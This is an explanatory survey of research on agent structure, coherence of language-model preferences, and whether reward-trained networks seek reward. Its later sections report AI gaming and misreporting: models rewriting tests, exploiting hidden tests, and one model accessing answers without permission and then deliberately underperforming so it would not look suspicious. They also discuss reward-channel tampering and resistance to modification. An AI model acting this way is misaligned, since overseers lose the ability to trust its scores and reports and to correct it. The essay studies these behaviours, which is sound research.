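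The obvious objection to the claim that agent-like behavior implies an agent-like architecture is a lookup table, which could replace any agent that acts over a limited time by listing its response to every possible sequence of observations. Garrabrant replied by widening the question to include the table's history, since an agent-like process might be needed to produce it. The claim then survives, but we can no longer use it to infer what is inside the system in front of us. A wasp's fixed routine, for example, would be evidence of search by natural selection rather than by the wasp.

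Alex Altair's *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024) looks for conditions that exclude the lookup table. In his working definition, an agent has a world model, a planning module that uses the model to predict the results of possible actions, and a representation of values that selects among those results. He suggests running every possible policy in a wide range of environments and keeping those that perform well. The range has to be wide because simple tricks can succeed in a narrow one. For example, a policy that follows the left-hand wall always gets out of a maze without loops.

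Altair then proposes a limit on the length of a policy's description. With 10 possible observations at each step, a table that covers 20 steps needs 10^20 rows for the last step alone, so any reasonable limit excludes it. The limit must still be loose enough to allow agents. Another option is to require good performance in environments for which the table has no rows. Altair hopes for a theorem that gives the least agent structure a policy can have, given its length, running time and performance. He acknowledges that there may be no such theorem, because some policies might perform perfectly with no agent structure.

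Readers of John Wentworth's *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022) looked for physical counterexamples. A nuclear bomb reliably changes many distant objects, but the result is disorder, and a large share of the possible outcomes are disordered. A virus can make a whole population cough without planning anything. The virus is the better counterexample, but it does only one thing, and one could require an agent to achieve many different goals.

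### What many goals require

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem about systems of this kind. It assumes an environment with a finite number of states, at least two actions, and probabilities that do not change over time. The agent can see the current state, and every state can be reached from every other.

The agent is a deterministic policy that takes a history and a goal and returns an action. The simplest goals are to reach some state now, next or eventually. Other goals are to complete a sequence of such steps, or any one of several sequences. A goal's *depth* n is the number of steps in its longest sequence. The agent must be competent at every goal up to depth n, meaning that its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. A perfect agent has δ = 0.

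Let P be the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state. The theorem says that one can calculate an estimate P̂ from the agent's policy alone, with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

Suppose P is 0.5 and the agent achieves only half the best possible success rate. If it can do this for goals of depth 101, the error is at most 0.1. For goals of depth 10,001, the error is at most 0.01.

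The proof extracts the probability by offering the agent a choice. Suppose that pulling a lever opens a door with an unknown probability p, and the agent can return to the lever as often as it likes. An experimenter gives it a goal that it can meet in either of two ways:

- After 10 pulls, the door has opened at most r times.
- After 10 pulls, the door has opened more than r times.

The two ways require different first moves, so the agent's first move shows which one it has chosen. The experimenter repeats the question for each value of r. If p is really 0.7, the chances are as follows.

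| r | At most r openings | More than r openings | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | more |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | more |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | at most |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | at most |

A perfect agent switches at r = 7. An experimenter who sees this can infer that p lies between about 0.65 and 0.74, and more pulls would narrow the range. If δ is 0.5, the chances at 6 and 7 are close enough that the agent may choose either way, so it might switch at 6, 7 or 8. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and result gives a complete model of the environment.

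The result does not extend to agents that optimize only for the next step. Richens and colleagues proved that nobody can recover the probabilities from such an agent's policy, even a perfect one. To open a door on the next step, the agent only needs to know which action is most likely to work, not how likely it is to work.

In experiments with a random environment of 20 states and 5 actions, the method also worked on agents that broke the theorem's assumptions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, but the method's average error still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents became able to handle deeper goals.

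This is stronger evidence than a utility function fitted to choices. Savage's theorem can assign beliefs and utilities to an agent without showing that the beliefs are true, whereas the probabilities recovered here are those of the real environment. It is also stronger than the good regulator theorem. Roger Conant and Ross Ashby claimed in 1970 that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system, but their proof allows a "model" that responds to every situation with the same action. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a broader version. Whenever a system keeps something within a target range, an observer can interpret the system as having and updating beliefs about its environment. But the observer supplies the interpretation, and the beliefs may be trivial, like the objective an observer could assign to a bottle cap.

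### Why a world model is not yet a planner

STRIPS has a stored goal, a search, and operators that describe what actions do. The theorem establishes something like the operators, but not the goal or the search.

Richens and colleagues say they have proved that the agent's policy contains a world model, but not that the agent uses it, for example to plan. The policy contains the model in the sense that the agent's choices provide enough information to reconstruct it. A huge table listing a good action for every goal and situation would meet the theorem's conditions, and an experimenter could extract the probabilities from it by asking the same questions. The table would therefore contain a world model in this sense without doing any search.

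*Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) answers that such a table would be infeasible in any complex setting, and concludes that a capable agent must model the world continuously as it acts. The point about size is persuasive, but the conclusion does not follow. A compact system has to exploit regularities in the environment, but it could do so with a formula, like Demski's missile, or with amortized optimization, where training produces a function that gives good answers directly.

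The theorem also does not imply that the agent has an explicit objective of its own, because the experimenter supplies a new goal with each question. Inverse reinforcement learning solves the opposite problem by inferring the goal from a policy and a model of the environment. Even with a perfect policy, it generally needs behavior from several environments to fully determine the reward function.

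*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) shows how little planning the proof requires. It extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and see only part of their environment, provided that δ is below one half. In its version of the lever problem, a perfect agent has to work out which of the two outcomes is more likely and make the right first move. After that it can wander at random because, with no deadline, it will eventually come across the lever often enough. Cifuentes notes that the result might not hold if slowness were penalized.

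## Do trained networks act as if they had a utility function?

A network could act as if it maximized expected utility even if it stored no utility function. According to an old argument, capable systems will come to act this way because those that don't will waste resources. Researchers have begun to test this prediction on language models, which are networks trained first to predict text and then to act as assistants.

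### The money pump

Yudkowsky's Arbital page *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* describes a traveler with circular preferences, who prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, Berkeley to San Jose, and San Jose to San Francisco. The traveler starts in Berkeley and will pay $50 for a taxi to any city they like better.

| Trip | Preference | Total spent |
|---|---|---|
| Berkeley to San Francisco | A over B | $50 |
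| San Francisco to San Jose | C over A | $100 |
| San Jose to Berkeley | B over C | $150 |

The traveler is back in Berkeley with $150 less and is ready to start again. Philosophers call this a *money pump*. It needs only one fee, which can be tiny. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) describes a version in which the agent makes the first two trades for free and pays a small sum only for the third.

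The traveler violates transitivity. A similar argument works against people who violate independence, another of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90 percent chance of $5 million, but prefer a 9 percent chance of $5 million to a 10 percent chance of $1 million. The second choice is the same as the first, except that there is only a 10 percent chance of getting to play. Someone with these preferences who holds the 10 percent chance of $1 million will therefore pay a penny to swap it for the 9 percent chance of $5 million. If they then learn that they do get to play, they will pay another penny to swap back, having spent two cents to end up with the gamble they started with.

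Yudkowsky argued that optimization tends to remove wasteful inconsistencies from an agent's behavior. The agent may notice that it is wasting money and change its habits, its programmers may notice first, or training may penalize the waste. He granted that perfect coherence takes too much computation for any real agent, but argued that a powerful agent should have enough computation to eliminate any inconsistency simple enough for people to predict. He concluded that highly optimized agents will look like expected-utility maximizers to us, even if a greater intelligence could find flaws in them.

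To say that a network acts as if it had a utility function is a claim about its behavior. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), Yudkowsky describes a hospital administrator, Robert, who wants to save as many lives as he can on a fixed budget. If Robert spends $1 million on a transplant that saves one person and turns down $10,000 of hygiene training that would save a hundred, he could save more people by moving the money. If no such improvement is possible, his choices fit some consistent price per life, apart from complications with options too large for his budget. Robert may never have thought of a price, and may consider it taboo to do so. He could search for a better budget by rearranging it until he can't see how to save anyone else, without ever using the price that describes his choices.

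Yudkowsky also listed ways the prediction could fail. Someone might build a powerful system by running fixed algorithms on enormous computers and then prevent it from improving itself. There might be an alternative to expected utility that nobody has thought of. Some inconsistencies might do an agent no harm, so there would be no pressure to remove them. He advised developers not to make a system's safety depend on its becoming coherent.

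### Objections and replies

Shah's *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018) starts from the fact that any behavior maximizes some utility function over complete histories. The traveler might prefer the history with three taxi rides to all others, in which case the $150 was well spent. The money pump reveals a mistake only if we assume the traveler cares about cities and money but not about the journey itself. Shah concludes that coherence alone does not make a system goal-directed in any sense that should worry us.

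One answer is to restrict what the utility function may depend on. John Wentworth's *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024) considers an agent that acts in a world without chance and cares only about the state of the world at a final time. The circular trip is then wasteful however the traveler ranks the three cities, provided that the traveler prefers more money to less. With this restriction, coherence rules out some behavior, but only for agents that care about final states, and we don't know in advance whether a trained network is one of them.

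The philosopher Elliott Thornley raised a different objection in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). He argued that no theorem shows that an agent must maximize expected utility or else be liable to follow a *dominated* strategy, one that is worse than some available alternative. Writers on AI safety often cite theorems as proof that agents must do so. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, for example, assumes completeness, meaning that the agent can compare any two options, so it does not show that an agent that can't compare some of its options will lose anything.

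Suppose someone cannot rank a job in Paris against a job in London, or the London job against the same Paris job with $100 less pay. They are not indifferent between Paris and London, because an indifferent person would prefer London to the lower-paid Paris job. A trader could persuade them to swap Paris for London, and then London for the lower-paid Paris job, leaving them $100 worse off. But they can protect themselves with the rule "never accept anything worse than an option I have already turned down". An agent with incomplete preferences therefore need not be exploitable. The philosopher Adam Bales has defended a similar view.

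Some readers rejected Thornley's title. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* uses the term more loosely, for theorems which state that behavior must be "viewable as consistent in way X, or else penalty Y happens", and such theorems exist. A commenter on Thornley's essay thought he needed a stronger case against completeness itself. The protective rule also makes incomplete preferences hard to see. A person who moves to London and then refuses the worse Paris job has behaved just like someone who prefers London. An observer would have to watch many such choices to notice that they don't follow a fixed ranking.

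Katja Grace argued in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) that the critics had overstated their case. Even if coherence is logically compatible with any behavior, an agent whose preferences conflict does worse by its own standards, and this creates a pressure to resolve the conflict. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* agrees that coherence does not logically require goal-directedness but that there is probably a pressure toward it. It also allows that some systems may not have preferences of the relevant type, and so may not be under this pressure at all.

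Grace's version is the most defensible, but it does not establish how strong the pressure is. The source of that pressure is not obvious for a language model. Learning to predict text rewards a network for imitating people, whose preferences are often inconsistent, and nobody offers it a circular series of trades during training. Training on long tasks with limited resources would penalize waste more directly. *Contra "Strong Coherence"* (2023), a forum essay, predicts that deep learning is unlikely to produce strongly coherent agents and calls the field's focus on them a mistake. By 2025, researchers could test such predictions.

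### Fitting utilities to forced choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 18 open and 5 proprietary language models on 500 possible outcomes. Some were personal ("You receive a kayak") and others global ("Global poverty rates decline by 10%"). The researchers described two outcomes to a model, asked which it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They usually asked each question ten times, and they also swapped the order of the outcomes, then pooled the answers into a probability that the model prefers one outcome to the other.

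To these probabilities they fitted a *Thurstonian* model, which gives each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x). The variance allows for inconsistent answers. The probability that the language model picks x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. If x has an average utility of 1, y has 0, and both variances are 0.5, the probability is Φ(1), or 84 percent. If x had an average utility of 2, it would be 98 percent.

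The larger the language model, the better its fitted utilities predicted choices left out of the fit. Mazeika and colleagues also sampled sets of three outcomes and checked for cycles like the traveler's. The probability of a cycle was below 1 percent in the largest models, compared with 25 percent for a model that chose by coin toss.

Three further tests looked for signs of expected-utility maximization:

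- **Lotteries.** The researchers fitted a utility to a gamble, such as a 50 percent chance of $100, and compared it with the average of the utilities of its results. The gap shrank as models grew. It also shrank when the models had to supply the probabilities themselves, as with the outcome that a Democrat wins the 2028 presidential election.
- **Means and ends.** In 20 small scenarios, one situation made a good result more likely than another did. Larger models valued the situations more nearly in proportion to where they led. The pattern disappeared when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities, for example by making hard work reduce the chance of a promotion.
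- **Open questions.** A typical question asked which painting the model would save from a fire in a museum. The largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems emerge in language models as the models get larger, and that some of the values are disturbing. They fitted a curve of the form a × ln(N) + b to the utility a model assigned to saving N lives in each country, then used the curves to calculate exchange rates between lives in different countries. OpenAI's GPT-4o would apparently trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

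These results are good evidence that large models answer this type of question consistently. For GPT-4o and its smaller version, the utilities also stayed much the same across seven languages, with typing errors, with different labels for the options, and after long passages of unrelated code. The open-ended questions come closest to testing whether a model acts on its utilities, but the model still only had to name a favorite.

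### Changing the question

All of these variations still forced the model to choose. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare lives in the same countries. On a four-point scale with no middle option, the model favored some countries over others. When they added a fifth option, "no preference", it chose that option for every pair of countries.

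Neither scale necessarily reveals the model's real values. Its developers probably trained it to treat nationalities equally when the question is explicit, so "no preference" may be a learned answer that hides a ranking. Mazeika and colleagues had noted that the model may deny such preferences if asked outright. But someone who has no preference and must choose will use some other basis, such as which country's name comes to mind more easily, and may do so consistently. A fitted utility function would represent this habit as a difference in the value placed on lives.

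"No preference" could also mean that the model is indifferent or that its preferences are incomplete. Adding one life to one side, like the $100 in the Paris example, could distinguish the two, because an indifferent agent would then choose that side.

Khan and colleagues found similar instability in four other leading models of the time. On 180 survey questions, reversing the order of the answers, or asking for a number instead of the full text, often changed the responses by more than the typical difference between people in different countries. They also had models compare pairs of job application letters written in contrasting cultural styles. Asking for reasons before the rating significantly changed the results on three of six cultural dimensions.

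### Tests from 2026

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) directly tested the problem of pooled answers in *Do large language models rank moral values?* They gave GPT-5.2, Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek and Llama 4 pairs of short stories, each describing a violation of one of seven moral principles, such as loyalty or fairness. The model had to pick the worse violation. The study used six sets of stories, arranged by severity, and presented each set in two orders, which made 60 sets of choices across the five models.

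In 36 of the 60 sets, a single ranking of the seven principles matched the more probable choice in every pair. Coin tosses would produce such a ranking only about once in 400 tries. But the model followed the ranking with at least 90 percent probability on every pair in only 8 sets. Reversing the order of the two stories changed the ranking, or created or eliminated a consistent one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one of Grok's sets, the reversal moved physical harm from the worst violation to the second-least bad.

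Wasson and colleagues then averaged each model's answers over all the sets and both orders. The averaged answers gave four of the five models a consistent ranking, and the four rankings were nearly identical, with physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least bad. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking did not match the ranking from any single set. To see how this can happen, suppose a model picks harm over disloyalty 95 percent of the time when harm comes first and 15 percent when it comes second. The average is 55 percent, which looks like a mild but steady preference, although the model is mostly responding to the order.

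Mazeika and colleagues also averaged over the two orders, so some of the coherence they found may have the same source. That would not explain why coherence increased with scale. Wasson and colleagues also had the models answer without first writing out their reasoning, and models that reason first sometimes reach different conclusions.

Averaging a model's answers can also hide consistent preferences. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) suggests that one model may contain several rankings, each consistent, and that a different one may govern each answer. The combined preferences can then be circular, as majority votes can be even when each voter's preferences are consistent. The paper tested seven open models, with between 7 and 35 billion weights, on comparisons of jokes, people in danger from a runaway car, city populations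 and the half-lives of isotopes. One model chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred sacrificing the old woman to sacrificing the athlete.

Their statistical test starts from a rule called *strong stochastic transitivity*. If a model usually picks x over y and y over z, it should pick x over z at least as often as it makes either of those choices. Even when the wording and order of the questions stayed fixed, the models broke this rule more often than a single ranking with the same random noise on every item could explain. The test does not quite refute the Thurstonian model in *Utility Engineering*, which lets some outcomes be noisier than others. If x and y have utilities of 2 and 1 with little noise, and z has a utility of 0 with a lot of noise, the model may pick x over y 99 percent of the time but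 x over z only 74 percent. But no Thurstonian model fits a true cycle, such as the one with the athlete.

A mixture of several rankings often predicted the answers better than a single ranking. For the runaway car, the effective number of rankings was 1 for Gemma 4 31B and almost 5 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. But it also took nearly 5 rankings to describe one model's answers to the factual question of which of two cities has more people. So separate "perspectives" inside the model are a doubtful explanation for at least some of the inconsistency, which may come from unreliable comparisons instead.

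*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) asked models to estimate amounts of money instead of making choices. If a model estimates that a person would pay $300 for one item and $100 for another, it should also estimate that the person would be indifferent between the first item and the second plus $200. The models' answers did not fit any single utility function. Because the models were estimating someone else's preferences, this is weaker evidence about any preferences of their own.

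For safety, it matters more whether a model's utilities influence anything besides its answers to questions about preferences. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first repeated the forced-choice method on seven recent models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4 percent of held-out choices. They then had each model write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for a supposed competition. If the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked either high or low. Other language models judged pairs of entries and were not told which outcome was at stake.

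| Comparison | How often the first entry won |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Instruction to make a strong effort against no such instruction | 76.8% |
| "You are world-class" against "You are skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

An agent that maximized the fitted utilities would have written better entries for the outcomes it ranked high. The models did not, though the effect of the effort instruction shows that they could have. The results for harmful outcomes show that a stated consequence can affect quality, although this may reflect training against helping with harm. The fitted utilities did not predict how the models behaved at an ordinary task. The models could still have preferences, because they may not have believed in the sponsor, or may treat good work as something they owe the user whatever the prize.

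*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar gap in games about money and the environment. The paper fitted preferences to models' answers and used them to predict choices in the last round, when there is nothing left to plan for. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model would earn for itself.

### Do failures look like the pursuit of a goal?

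Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, approached coherence through mistakes. An AI that consistently pursued the wrong goal should go wrong in the same way each time. If its failures vary from one attempt to the next, they look more like accidents. The researchers ran each model many times on the same task and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the average answer and the correct one, while variance measures how far individual answers spread around their average. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance. In this illustration, the correct answer is 10.

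| Four answers | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14, 14, 14, 14 | 14 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| 12, 16, 12, 16 | 14 | 16 | 4 | 0.2 |
| 6, 14, 6, 14 | 10 | 0 | 16 | 1 |

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025, on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned before answering, or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. Variance still made up a larger share of the error in the long attempts, although they were about as accurate as the short ones.

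Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with model size, though this trend was noisy. Averaging several attempts reduced the variance, as statistical theory predicts. A larger reasoning budget also helped slightly in most cases.

In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained networks of different sizes to imitate an optimizer. Each network was given a point on a bowl-shaped surface and had to predict the next downhill step that a hand-written program would take. It then followed its own predictions from one point to the next. Larger networks got closer to the bottom, and their bias fell faster than their variance. The researchers took this to mean that a network learns the right objective sooner than it learns to pursue it reliably over many steps. They expect advanced AI's failures at complex tasks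 to resemble industrial accidents more often than the steady pursuit of a bad goal.

One reason not to read these results as evidence about a model's goals is that inconsistent answers can come from ignorance. A model whose only goal is to answer a chemistry question correctly may give a different wrong answer each time because it lacks the knowledge to find the right one. Even a perfect expected-utility maximizer, with entirely coherent preferences, may guess at random between answers it considers equally likely.

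Error-incoherence is also a ratio, so it can rise while a model becomes more consistent. If bias² falls from 60 to 4 and variance falls from 40 to 16, the share of error due to variance rises from 40 to 80 percent. For the safety questions with open answers, the researchers measured how much the text of the answers varied, but differently worded answers can serve the same aim. The comparison of long and short attempts also leaves the direction of cause unclear, because a model may write more on an attempt where it has already become confused.

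The imitation experiment is more relevant, but its networks learned to copy single steps. Their training did not reward them for reaching the bottom or correcting earlier errors, so it is not surprising that errors built up.

Hägele and colleagues acknowledge the most important limit of their work. They divide bias into a model's departure from its training objective and that objective's departure from what people intended. The second part was close to zero in their experiments because the tasks had clear correct answers. The experiments therefore could not reveal the kind of failure that most concerns people who worry about misaligned goals. Where developers reward the wrong thing, Hägele and colleagues expect the second part to dominate as models improve, because the other sources of error shrink.

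### What a fit shows about the inside

A good fit is not trivial, because the Thurstonian model describes all 124,750 possible pairs among 500 outcomes with only 1,000 numbers. Such a fit at least partly meets Yudkowsky's test for calling something an optimizer, since the model is a short description that predicts new choices. But the model covers answers to only one kind of question, and Zhou and Ackerman's competition shows that it may predict little outside those questions.

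Mazeika and colleagues also looked for utilities inside the networks. They gave each network descriptions of outcomes and trained *linear probes*, which compute weighted sums of the network's internal activity, to estimate each outcome's utility. In larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. The researchers concluded that the networks represent utility internally.

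The probes show that the information is present, but a network that predicts text can use it for things other than choosing. For example, information about whether people would welcome an event helps predict the tone of the next sentence. To show that the network chooses by this quantity, researchers would have to alter the activity that encodes it and check whether the network's choices change to match. Even that would show only that the network evaluates options, not that it searches through plans, because a network can answer a forced choice by comparing two numbers.

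A poor fit to a utility function does not rule out a planner either. The Monte Carlo version of AIXI samples possible futures at random, so it may choose differently on two runs from the same situation. Its choices would then fit imperfectly, even though its programmers gave it a fixed objective and a search procedure.

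## Does a network trained on reward seek reward as AIXI does?

AIXI's utility function is the total reward it receives, and it would take any action that raises the expected total, including seizing control of the reward's source. Developers also use reward to train neural networks through *reinforcement learning*, in which a network attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and a training program adjusts the network's weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. The training program uses reward to change the network, whereas AIXI uses it to choose actions. Experiments are needed to find out whether a trained network also pursues reward.

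### What reward does in each system

AIXI observes reward as an input in every cycle. It predicts the rewards that would follow each course of action and takes the action with the highest expected total.

*Policy-gradient* methods, which developers commonly use to train language models on tasks, keep the reward outside the network:

1. The network takes in a situation s and assigns a probability to each possible action.
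2. The training program draws an action a according to those probabilities and carries it out.
3. The grader returns a reward R.
4. The program changes the network's weights θ by

Δθ = α × R × ∇θ log πθ(a | s)

Here πθ(a | s) is the probability the network gave the action, and ∇θ log πθ(a | s) is the change in the weights that would raise that probability fastest. α sets the step size. A large reward therefore makes the action much more likely in similar situations, a reward of zero changes nothing, and a negative reward makes the action less likely.

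Suppose a network has a single weight θ and goes right with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The grader gives 1 for going right and 0 for going left. If θ starts at 0 and the learning rate α is 1, the network goes right half the time at first. The first time it goes right, θ rises to 0.5 and the probability to 62 percent. The next time, the probability rises to 71 percent. The network never receives the reward as an input. If the grader switches to rewarding left after training ends, the network will keep going right, whereas AIXI would detect the change and respond.

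A network trained on reward can still represent reward. Developers can supply the reward as an input. A language model's training text also describes graders, and the model may find the test files for its task on the computer it is using. But under the update rule, a network can earn high reward without representing it.

### The delusion box

AIXI would seize its reward channel because its equation adds up the rewards the agent receives, whatever their cause. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, modeled the opportunity to do this as a "delusion box", a device between the world and the agent's sensors. With each ordinary action, the agent also sends the box a program that can alter the next percept before it arrives. In a real machine, the equivalent might be reprogramming the hardware that delivers the reward.

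Let P be the agent's probability that its world contains such a box, and let rewards run from 0 to 1. Setting the box to print a reward of 1 is worth at least P per step. If the agent ignores the box, it expects an average reward r̄ in worlds that have one and at most 1 in worlds that don't, so ignoring it is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P). The agent will therefore use the box, at the latest, once

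P > 1 / (2 − r̄)

The threshold is 67 percent if honest work yields an average reward of 0.5, and 91 percent if it yields 0.9. A higher reward for honest work delays the takeover but does not prevent it, because further evidence can always raise P.

Ring and Orseau compared four ideal agents that differ in what they value.

| Agent | What it values | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking, like AIXI | Reward received | Sets the reward to 1 |
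| Goal-seeking | Observations that meet a goal, the sooner the better | Prints the shortest observations that meet it |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next input | Prints something easy to predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | Inputs that rule out many hypotheses | Does not rely on it, because it learns little from its own output |

Replacing reward with a goal therefore doesn't prevent tampering if the goal is defined by what the agent observes. STRIPS avoids the problem only because it has no operator for tampering with its camera.

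In a second version, the environment can also rewrite the agent's code. Ring and Orseau argued that, in a simplified case, the best reward-seeking agent then behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to keep its own code intact. Once the box supplies the maximum reward, the remaining threat is a change to the program that operates the box. The agent can fake the reward without altering its other observations, so it can still detect threats. A large part of why people fear a powerful reward-seeker is that it would have a reason to resist any attempt to modify it.

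### The case against reward as the target

Vladimir Mikulik, a co-author of the mesa-optimizer paper, argued in 2019 that being *optimized* for something differs from *optimizing* for it. Just as natural selection optimized people for leaving descendants without making that their aim, training may optimize a network for reward while the network pursues something else or nothing at all. This distinction doesn't depend on Mikulik's further claim that a network cannot be pursuing reward if it chooses its actions without access to the reward. That claim is too strong, since a student can aim for a good grade before seeing any grades.

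Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) developed the argument as it applies to policy-gradient training. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. This definition concerns choices, so an agent could meet it without running a search or storing any representation of reward.

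Turner's example is a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts trash in a can. Just before each press, the robot's network was processing things like the sight of trash and the movement of its arm, so the update strengthens those computations. Turner describes this by saying that "reward chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". Later the robot may work out that the button causes the updates. By then it is disposed to tidy up, and it can foresee that if it pressed the button, it would turn into a robot that presses buttons and leaves trash on the floor, so it has a reason to leave the button alone.

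Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm eventually learns the policy that earns the most reward. Turner replied that their conditions fail in practice, because an agent would have to try every action, including the ones that would destroy it. He accepted that AIXI would take over its reward, but he did not think AIXI was the limit of any real training process.

Turner argued that training selects for whatever accompanies reward as strongly as for reward itself, so selection for high reward does not show that the network seeks reward. In Hubinger's small mazes, for example, selecting for reward also selects for reaching exits and for reaching green arrows, and training cannot favor one of these over the others.

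The answer depends on whether reward coincides with the intended task, and in practice graders make mistakes. Suppose that on 5 tasks out of 100, a faulty test accepts a shortcut and rejects every honest solution. A network that does the intended task can score at most 95, while one that works out what each test accepts can score 100, so training favors the second. Training may also favor a disposition to find out what the grader rewards because it earns reward across tasks as different as mazes, sonnets and programming, whereas a disposition to tidy up earns reward only where there is trash. Turner allowed for this possibility in 2022, and noted that he had not analyzed networks that learn language before reinforcement learning begins. Such networks already have a concept of reward, which an update can strengthen. He has since said that this makes reward-seeking more likely than he had thought,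 though he still expects ordinary training not to produce it by itself.

### Models that exploit their graders

*Reward hacking* usually means scoring well in a way the designers did not want. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) define it as optimizing an imperfect proxy for the true reward in a way that leads to poor performance on the true reward. This definition compares two scores without considering motives, so a coding model that deletes a failing test is hacking its reward whether it seeks the reward or has only learned a habit of editing test files.

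Much of the laboratory evidence is of this kind. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by the evaluation group Apollo Research and OpenAI, reviews several cases. The evaluator METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's hidden tests. Redwood Research, a safety group, rewarded two models for code that passed its tests, and both learned to rewrite the tests. Reinforced habits could explain these results, although GPT-5.6 Sol's exploit would be an elaborate habit.

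Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is harder to classify. It accessed the correct answers without permission, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". An agent that cared only about its score on that task, and expected no check, would have submitted the perfect answers. The model's reasoning took into account how someone might react, so this was more than a habit of cheating, but we can't tell from the episode what it was trying to protect.

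OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) examined models' written reasoning during part of the reinforcement learning used to produce o3, before any safety training. The model increasingly reasoned about how its work would be scored or monitored, both in safety tests and in hard engineering tasks. It also searched more often for the grader on its computer. In a test that pressures the model to falsify records, this kind of reasoning became more common even though the total amount of reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning does not explain the increase.

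Successful reward hacking remained very rare during training, so it probably did not reinforce the model's reasoning about the grader. Such reasoning may help with honest work, just as thinking about what an examiner will look for helps a student. OpenAI could not determine from the written reasoning why the model took misaligned actions, and safety training did not settle the question. After that training, the share of attempts with reasoning about the grader fell only from 62 to 58 percent in a test with an impossible programming task. In the record-keeping test, it fell from 55 to 3 percent, and misaligned actions fell from 95 percent to under 1 percent, but the model may have either changed its reasons or stopped writing them down.

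According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5 internally represents tasks that are easy to exploit differently from tasks that are not. When researchers altered the network's activity to counteract its representation of the grader, its behavior changed and its training reward fell. This experiment shows that the network uses the information, whereas the utility probes in the previous section showed only that information was present. A network can therefore come to represent the process that scores it, as AIXI does, even though the update rule does not require this. It is a separate question whether the network aims for approval or uses it as a clue to what the task requires.

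### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A habit and the pursuit of reward should come apart when a model learns that the grader rewards something new. The habit will persist, while a reward-seeker will change its behavior. Højmark and colleagues tested this as follows:

1. They wrote thousands of documents, such as news articles and training manuals, describing a world in which an OpenAI grader rewards one style of Python code and users prefer another. For example, the grader might favor a compact way of building lists and the users an explicit loop.
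2. They wrote a matching set with the two preferences swapped.
3. They trained one copy of a model on each set. The documents described only what the grader and the users preferred, never what an AI did in response.
4. They gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and compared the code.

If F is the share of programs written in the compact style, the measure is

F(grader prefers compact, users prefer loops) − F(grader prefers loops, users prefer compact)

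A positive result means that the model sides with the grader over the user. The test requires the two to conflict because, in early trials without a conflict, models that learned one party's preferences tended to attribute the same preferences to others. A model trying to please users would therefore have looked like a reward-seeker.

The researchers checked the method on three models, each trained to please a known party. It correctly identified the party for the models trained to please the grader and OpenAI's leadership. The model trained to please users slightly favored the grader in three of the four sets of tasks, perhaps because the model already leaned toward the grader before this training.

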